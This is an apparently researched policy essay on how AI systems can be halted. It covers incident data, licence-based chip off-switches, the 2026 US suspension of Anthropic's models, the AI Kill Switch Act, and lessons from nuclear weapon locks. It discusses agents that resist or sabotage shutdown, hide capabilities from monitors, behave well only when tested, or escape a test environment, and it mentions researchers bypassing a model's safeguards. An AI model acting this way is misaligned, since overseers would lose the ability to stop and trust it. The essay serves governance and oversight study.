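The study counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but this did not count as a stop because the harm was already complete.

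Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies that withdrew their own products, from agencies and courts, and from platforms or cloud providers that cut a system off.

Where there was no stop, Perez asked what had prevented one. In 340 incidents somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology for it did not exist or nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it. Which of the two was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm:

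| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Sometimes no one has the authority to stop a system, as with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used it for years although researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it.

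For autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This seems to offer only limited support for building better stop mechanisms for AI agents, because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The database also contains little evidence about the agents that worry safety researchers most, since only two of its 1,213 incidents involved a system that appeared to resist a stop.

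Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents. Each applied the same written rules without access to the other's answers. They agreed in 80 percent of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements through personal review and rules fixed in advance, and decided any that remained against the study's thesis.

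Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. The error rate for the whole set is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

The finding about missing authority also depends on a rule that Perez gave the models, which was to treat AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez reasoned that victims mainly lacked someone with a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the share of cases in which authority was missing would fall from 80 to 41 percent. The finding for physical harm depends less on this rule, which mainly concerns other kinds of harm.

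The 80 percent figure also does not apply to AI failures in general. The database collects reported harms, so a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it.

### Weapons principles in AI practice

The designers of coded locks for warheads worried most about thieves bypassing the lock. The everyday equivalent for AI agents is a permission check in ordinary software. A widely used catalogue of software risks, which Perez cites, recommends giving an AI application only the permissions its task requires and having a person approve consequential actions. These checks work only if they cover every route to the action.

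Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small locking circuits into each chip that runs AI models. Each circuit would control a simple but essential operation and perform it only if the circuit had recently received a valid authorization, or licence. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 percent of a chip.

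Like a warhead's strong links, these circuits add protection only if they don't share a fault. A single design error could defeat all of 10,000 identical circuits, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs that rest on different assumptions. Ansari places off-switches in chips in a category for ideas that are plausible but have no working prototypes and still need research and development.

The chip lock also makes stopping the default. The chips would stop unless somebody renewed their licence, much as bombers under positive control turned back unless they received a further order. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to stolen chips that are hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that allow a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts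 down or runs at reduced capacity. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip without a licence would run at 1 percent of its normal performance.

The length of the licence is a trade-off between missed and wrong stops. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down chips in legitimate use. But if officials refused to renew a licence because an agent was misbehaving, the agent could carry on for days. A one-hour licence would stop the agent sooner, but a network failure of just over an hour could stop every chip that depended on the network.

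Stopping the chip does not necessarily leave the agent's work in a safe state. A warhead is inert once its weak link has failed, but an agent may stop halfway through a transaction or while controlling a machine. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define one. Perez proposes a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. This would give people time to intervene, although delaying some urgent actions would do harm.

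Some American weapons disable themselves when they sense tampering. Ansari describes a similar proposal for AI chips, in which a second processor in a sealed enclosure would supervise the chip. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They say strong physical protection could take several years. A false alarm would ruin an expensive chip. The device would protect only the hardware, so a copy of the model could still run on chips without it.

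Petrie's design keeps the chip's secrets elsewhere, just as a modern warhead does not store the signal that operates its strong link. The authorizer would hold the secret keys that create licences. Most of the circuits would need only a public key, which can check a licence but not create one, so taking such a circuit apart would reveal nothing useful. It is harder to keep an agent's own passwords and digital keys elsewhere, because the program that acts for the agent needs them to do its work.

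Somebody still has to guard the secret keys, which poses the same dilemma that weapons planners faced with PAL codes. Anyone who stole the keys could license any number of chips, but if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys. Ansari compares a related idea, requiring several parties to approve a large training run, to the two-person rule. But nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when a party does not respond.

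Flight termination systems on rockets need a command channel that does not depend on the equipment whose failure they guard against. Perez recommends similar independence for AI agents, so that an agent cannot decide whether a valid stop command applies to it or disable the mechanism that enforces the command. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez also recommends a clearly marked manual stop that anyone can use without a password. Perez gives the example of an agent that lets a kitchen oven overheat when the only person home is a child without an account.

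The people who give the stop command also need evidence that something is wrong. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of agents' violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. But the UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that recent models are harder to oversee, which makes the evidence for ordering any stop less reliable.

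Rocket ranges check the destruct system before every mission, and Sandia hired outsiders to attack its locks. AI companies have published little about comparable tests. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and most developers disclosed almost nothing about how to stop their agents. The companies may run tests they don't publish, but the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no provision for halting a model that is already running.

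Microsoft's internal standard comes closer. It requires developers to describe how they would turn features off or return to an earlier version, and how long the change would take to reach everywhere the system runs. Only a drill can show whether that estimate is right, but a full drill on a popular service would interrupt its users, so companies have a reason to avoid one.

### The dispute over off-switches in chips

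Most published arguments for off-switches concern who may use AI chips, not how to stop a particular agent quickly. Petrie argues that companies and governments often place powerful chips where there is little oversight, and that a lock would make theft and diversion less useful. A lock would also help if the risks changed quickly, for example if a leading laboratory discovered that a common way of developing AI produced dangerous systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and calls renewable licences a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large-scale AI development, even after the chips had been sold and installed.

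NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected such controls in an August 2025 statement. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the statement to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Chinese regulators had just summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, while American policymakers were considering requirements for tracking chips. The company therefore had a commercial reason to reassure both sides.

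NVIDIA's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It mainly argues that such a switch creates a single point of failure. Strategic Air Command had a similar fear that an enemy could use a self-destruct system against its missiles. The consequences could be widespread, because hospital scanners and air-traffic control radar rely on NVIDIA's processors.

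NVIDIA supports this with the example of the Clipper Chip, which the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the built-in access made people trust it less. The comparison is imperfect because the Clipper Chip exposed private messages, which an off-switch need not do, but in both cases the authorities hold a secret that is valuable to anyone who can steal it.

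Parts of the objection do not apply to Petrie's design. The statement repeatedly criticizes secret controls, but Petrie's is public. The chip has no "off" command for a hacker to send, and thousands of separate circuits are not a single point of failure. Because the proposal is for specialized AI chips, it would not require a lock in every medical scanner or game console.

The weak point would be the system that issues the licences. An attacker could stop large numbers of legitimate chips by destroying the keys or cutting off renewals for long enough. Someone who stole the keys or found a way to forge licences could unlock chips that should stay locked. Petrie acknowledges the risks to the keys and suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a single theft.

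NVIDIA also compares the off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Better security would not resolve this complaint, because the owner would still need somebody else's permission to use the chip. Ansari considers the political objection to remote shutdown more important than the technical one, since many governments would not accept a foreign power's control over their computers. Requiring several governments to agree before chips are disabled might help, but nobody has worked out the details.

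NVIDIA is right that off-switches would give attackers a new target. Whether they are worth that risk depends on how likely attackers are to succeed and how much harm unlicensed chips would otherwise do, and nobody has reliable figures for either. The case for off-switches is stronger against stolen chips than against runaway agents, because a stolen chip loses its value even if it takes a few days to disable, while an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time.

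### Copies, updates and an agent that understands its controls

In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from nuclear weapons. They found the comparison "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They noted that governments developed nuclear weapons and kept tight control of them, while private companies lead AI development. They also thought a wider variety of people could misuse AI systems, even those with safeguards.

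Software is also much easier to copy than a warhead. Disabling a warhead takes that weapon out of use, but somebody can restart a halted agent on another server from a copy of its program and model. To stop the agent permanently, people have to find every copy. Perez notes that outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, and that further training can make a modified copy hard to recognize.

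Developers also change AI systems often, whereas a warhead's design may stay the same for years. An update to the model, the program around it or the tools it can use may open a route around an existing control, so the stop mechanism has to be tested again after each significant change.

Chips change much more slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into them would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Agents would therefore keep running on chips without the controls for five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on scattered computers connected by the ordinary internet. If this method also works for the most capable models, control over large clusters of chips will matter less.

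The hardest difference to deal with is that an agent may understand how people watch and stop it. Testers therefore have to consider whether it behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Perez warns that a more capable system may be better at judging which misbehaviour people would detect, and may limit itself to misbehaviour they would miss. A fall in recorded incidents could then mean that agents had become either safer or better at avoiding detection.

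## Who may order an AI system shut down

All of these controls need someone with the authority to use them. In June 2026 the US government halted a commercial AI model already in wide public use, and it had to use a law written for exports to do so.

On June 9, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either version without a licence, wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real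 time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with senior officials the day before the order (Nolan, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story by Freifeld and Shepardson, reports that Lutnick's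 letter also mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull the model and had never before mentioned a national security threat.

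The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. Amodei reportedly argued with officials in several calls before the letter came, so the company already knew about the complaint over the bypass. But a dispute over a narrow bypass did not amount to notice of a threat to national security.

Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot judge whether the stop was needed. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the bypass revealed little that people could not get from other models, but they don't show who was using the bypass. According to a news report that Nolan cites, officials suspected a group linked to China, though their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company. The order was worded to cover foreigners, but it cut off Americans as well.

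Access returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Ending the shutdown this way had a drawback, because the filter also rejected more harmless requests during routine coding.

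A British member of parliament said hospitals in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

### A power borrowed from export law

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers normally use an AI model over the internet, and export rules do not control remote access.

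An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out another mismatch. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals in general, including those from allied countries. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, which seems fair given what was public at the time.

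Only one department had to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that letters of this kind need no formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments review applications for export licences, so stopping a model that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people required less agreement within the government than an ordinary licence does.

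Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies, when it should use rules that apply to everyone.

A presidential order on AI, signed earlier in June, set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government before release. Perez points out that it does not specify who may order a running system halted. OpenAI also delayed a model that month at the government's request, under protest and under voluntary agreements. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

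### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create such a process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. The company must also offer that technology to others, for example through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

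A threshold based on cost becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of developing a given system halved every year, one that costs $400 million today would cost $100 million in two years and would no longer be covered. The bill therefore requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, taking the systems' capabilities into account.

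The Secretary would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from computing outputs, which engineers call inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how the last of these differs from the first. The last could mean deleting running copies, halting further training or turning off the service.

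The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. A company might slow the system down, limit its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill does not require the Secretary to adopt graduated measures, although a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists a graduated framework among the things the bill would establish.

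An emergency order requires more than a risk. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which can be any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
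- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the fourth could include a customer-service agent that hands out refunds to improve its ratings. The main protection against absurd results is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

Companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is a long time if the Secretary needs the report to decide on an emergency order. By Perez's account, OpenAI took four days in July 2026 to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Under this rule, it could have waited another two weeks before telling the department.

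The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Unlike the second crew in a missile launch, the officials consulted would not have a vote. One official could stop a system quickly, but nobody else in the government would have the formal power to block a mistaken order before it took effect.

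A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It must also report to Congress on the incident and the action it ordered. The bill does not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown, although the department's rules might.

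The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then is denied. A company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer from the official who issued the order. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill does not specify whether the court may suspend the order while it considers the case.

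These rules treat a missed shutdown as worse than a mistaken one. That is sensible when a system is attacking hospitals, but mistakenly shutting down a system that hospitals depend on is harmful.

The department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and up to $20 million for each day that it breaches the emergency provisions. At the higher maximum, fines for 25 days would total $500 million, which equals the yearly revenue that brings a company under the law. Minor violations and technical defects don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

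Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. According to Perez, Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI systems by early October. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Would it have covered June and July?

The sponsors say their bill addresses both the June export controls and the July break-in at Hugging Face. The text fits neither case neatly.

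In June the government was worried about what people might do with Fable 5, but the bill's emergency power begins only after an incident, and nobody had publicly shown any harm. A user who talks a model out of its safeguards does not obviously cause any of the four kinds of incident. The Secretary might call it a loss of control, because the bill's examples include a system that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context". But Amazon's researchers apparently found the bypass by testing the model, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

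The bill could still have helped in June, because its third required capability would let a company suspend a suspicious pattern of use without withdrawing a model from everyone. That would have given the two sides a narrower measure to negotiate. However, the bill would not change the Commerce Department's export powers, so the government could send another letter like Lutnick's.

The July attack began during an evaluation, and the bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing" from covered incidents. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once hundreds of agents had left it. On that reading, the attack was a covered incident. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The first reading is more sensible, since the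 exclusion would otherwise protect a company whose test had failed to contain its agents. The bill could settle the matter by stating that the exclusion ends when a system acts outside its test environment.

The exclusion is clearer for a failure that stays inside the laboratory. If a model sabotages its own shutdown during an evaluation, the company does not have to report it and the Secretary cannot issue an order. A good reason for this is that testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown order each time they succeeded would be tempted to test less. But without reports, the Secretary would miss early evidence that a model resists being stopped. Requiring companies to report serious test results, without the threat of an order, would avoid both problems.

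Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. A company that offers no AI services to third parties is not covered, however capable its system. Coverage is less certain for a company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one for its own research. The bill defines a covered system by its development cost, whether or not outsiders can use it, and requires the company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include the internal model. But the conditions about customers and revenue refer to "such technology", so the company could argue that the law covers it only for the model it sells. The press release also suggests this narrower reading, since it refers to incidents in which a *deployed* model goes rogue.

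The Secretary could probably close this gap when revising the definitions of covered companies and systems each year. The Secretary cannot revise the definition of an incident, so only Congress could change the exclusion for tests.

### California, Europe and the forty instruments

California had already considered a broader duty. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training one of the largest models, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to the California Legislature's text of the bill. The duty would have applied whether or not the developer ever sold the model, because it began before training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

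In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked a group of experts, among other things, how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model before it does more harm.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the recommendations published on November 18. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

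The independent tests would cover training, development and deployment, so they could include a model that no customer had used yet. The recommendations resemble SB 1047 more than the federal bill here. The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would then have to define an emergency and decide how a company can challenge an order.

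If both proposals became law, either California or the federal government could stop the same system. Wrong stops would become more likely, as they do whenever either of two devices can stop a machine, and a company might need both governments to agree before it could restart the system.

The EU's AI Act gives this power to the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system. Article 14 requires that they can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, without asking a government first. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so companies may not have to comply yet.

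An overseer with a stop button can act within seconds on a problem they see on their screen. But they may not know about a problem that affects every customer of a model, and they have no power over other companies' systems. A national authority can order a stop for all users but may learn of the problem days later. A country with only one of these powers would fail to stop some systems that the other could have stopped.

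Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again.

The AI Kill Switch Act does better on preservation, since it would require companies to keep the weights and operating data, but it has no provisions for restarting. In June the two sides had to improvise a cautious sequence, starting with a new safeguard and government tests, then restoring access to a small group of trusted users and finally to everyone. Perez thinks current laws almost entirely neglect this kind of staged reopening.

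### Who decides, what goes off and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that calls for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when pulling it is justified. The federal bill's sponsors had addressed much the same concerns in July. In the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, they said that the government needs a clear authority and process, and that graduated measures would match the response to the severity of the incident.

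Their answer is good on the first point, because the bill names the official who decides. It is only partly convincing on the second, because the bill lists milder measures than a full shutdown but does not say what a full shutdown includes. Customers may run modified versions of a model, and a company that has published a model's weights cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

The objection is strongest on evidence. The bill requires the Secretary to "determine" that an incident has occurred, but sets no standard of proof and does not require the Secretary to show the company the evidence, which was Anthropic's main complaint in June. The list of incidents also includes concealed intentions, which may be very hard to establish in an AI system. An emergency power needs some room for judgement, since officials who wait for proof may act too late. But they could give the company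 a short statement of their evidence with the order or soon after, so that it has something specific to answer within its 48 hours. Perez would go further and give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop depends on.

A commentary in CyberScoop calls on Congress to reject the bill because a mandatory shutdown control could become a weakness in the country's digital infrastructure. It cites the Clipper Chip, as NVIDIA did in opposing off-switches in chips, and recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead. The comparison is weaker for this bill than for off-switches in chips, because the bill would not give the government a channel into anyone's computers. Officials would send an order to a company, which would then use its own controls. Anthropic already had such controls when it withdrew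 its models in June. The danger of misuse would be greater if the department's rules required a new remote control, or if a company could not tell a genuine order from a forged one.

All of this assumes that the company is willing and able to obey. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough. If companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court. The federal bill also relies on the courts, since it lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue.

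Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Officials would first have to find the computers running the agent. Even then, cutting them off from the grid might not be enough. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

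## Why the people in charge weaken their own controls

A company that can halt its AI system on command may not want to. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave each company to maintain its own shutdown controls and to report the incidents that might bring an order against it. Nuclear commanders were similarly responsible for controls they had not asked for, and they often neglected or loosened them. The people who operate a control have to deal with its delays and breakdowns, such as a flat battery for a coded lock. Most of the benefit goes to others, and nobody can point to it because it consists of things that never happen, such as a theft that the lock prevented.

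### Why the services opposed coded locks

When the idea of coded locks reached Washington, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed it, as did the generals who ran Strategic Air Command (SAC) and NATO's forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They cared more about readiness and considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe" already.

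Their objections had some basis. An early version of the lock took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to open after the crew entered the right code, and a base under attack might not have had that long. Stevens recalls that the locks' batteries and chargers became unreliable once they were in use in Europe. Some officers thought that civilians had forced poor hardware on them, and a few still resented it decades later.

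The two possible failures would also have hurt different people. A commander whose weapons stayed locked in a war would have failed at his main task, but the theft of an unlocked weapon would mostly have harmed people outside his command.

President Kennedy had halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons among the NATO allies after reading the congressional committee's report on how poorly the United States controlled them. The services eventually accepted the locks because commanders could then spread the weapons out in a crisis, which made them harder to destroy or capture, while Washington still controlled their use. The Joint Chiefs had therefore been wrong to think that a lock could only reduce readiness.

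Sandia also sent engineers to Europe. Two of them helped officers devise a system for managing and releasing the codes. Their successors worked with the troops on the faulty batteries and reported back so that Sandia could improve the design. Stevens says this eased some of the worst resentment.

### Twelve years after Kennedy's order

Air Force units received the first lock kits, for one missile, only about seven months after the money became available, according to Stevens. Finishing the installation of the locks took much longer.

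Turkey was a particular worry. According to the National Security Archive, congressional staff told State Department officials in the 1960s that the leaders of an army coup there might seize "inadequately protected weapons". The staff had heard that NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, twice came close to ordering all the weapons out during the 1960 coup, though he later denied it.

In 1974 fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger then learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons still had no coded locks, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of them. Kennedy had ordered the locks twelve years earlier, and the programme to fit them was supposed to finish in 1964. Fitting the missing locks reportedly took another two years.

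In 1981, about half of the weapons in Europe still relied on the mechanical stopgap, which was a generation or more out of date. Military resistance explains only part of the delay, because some weapons were hard to refit. The President's order could go unfulfilled this long without anyone defying him, because the people responsible for the weapons had more urgent things to do.

### The row of zeros

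The best-known accusation that a military service disabled its own locks concerns the Minuteman missile. Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had installed locks on the missiles but set the combination to all zeros so that the locks would not hinder a wartime launch. Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. By his account, crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit.

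Blair described this to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, who believed he had personally made sure the missiles had locks. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

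Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. In the one in force in June 1973, the eight dials on the panel for unlocking the missiles are set at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Its launch checklist has the crew turn a switch on that panel but includes no step for entering an unlock code. The manual of March 1978 includes one. SAC's official history for 1977 explains that SAC removed the enabling code from the launch centres that year, so crews would have to receive it as part of a launch order.

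These documents are strong evidence for Blair's main point, that before 1977 a crew did not need a code from outside to unlock its missiles. (A prompt launch still needed a vote from another crew.) They do not settle whether the zeros were the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available, and the SAC history implies that the launch centre held one. The equipment may therefore have stored a real code, while the zeros were just the resting position of dials that nobody used. In that case the Air Force's denial was literally true but did not address whether crews needed a code from outside.

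Blair's own descriptions vary on this. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, Blair (2014) wrote that crews needed no unlock codes before 1977. That account fits the documents better than the claim that there was a secret code and everyone knew it.

SAC's motive is also unproven. Blair says SAC worried more about locks blocking a launch than about unauthorized launches. That is plausible, but he cites no order showing who chose the zeros or why. It is also unclear whether SAC disobeyed anyone, because Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons for NATO, and officials put off a decision on Minuteman the following year. McNamara was recalling events from about forty years earlier.

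The change in 1977 is easier to explain. Blair had pressed the Air Force to take terrorism more seriously, and that year he and Garry Brewer published an article calling for working locks. But the SAC history connects the new panels to a programme called Rivet Save, which let one of the two officers in a launch centre sleep on duty. Blair explains that SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and so need more rest. He adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule. With only one officer awake, SAC no longer wanted the code in the room. As with the locks in Europe, the service accepted a stricter control when it gained something from it.

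### Permission given in advance

Presidents also weakened the controls, and they had the legal power to do so. In the clearest case, Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. The commanders included the head of SAC and those in charge of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the instructions with parts still blacked out.

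The instructions applied to major attacks on the United States or on large American forces abroad. They did not always require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons first. If a conventional invasion of West Germany had overwhelmed American troops, for example, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. The permission lasted only until he could contact the President or a successor.

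Eisenhower knew this was dangerous. He objected that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he had officials tighten the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

Eisenhower wanted to keep an enemy from blocking retaliation by killing him or cutting his communications. The President was the right person to weigh that danger against the danger of a war he had not ordered. But the secrecy kept almost everyone else from questioning his decision. Burr reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the weapons or even try to expel American forces. Scholars first mentioned the instructions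 in print in the early 1980s, but documents proving their existence did not appear until 1998, in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*.

The permission stayed in force after the President who gave it left office. Kennedy's advisers feared it would lead to an unauthorized launch and urged him to end it. According to Blair, Kennedy worried that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing with the military, so he left the permission in place without renewing it. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order a launch if he lost contact with Kennedy.

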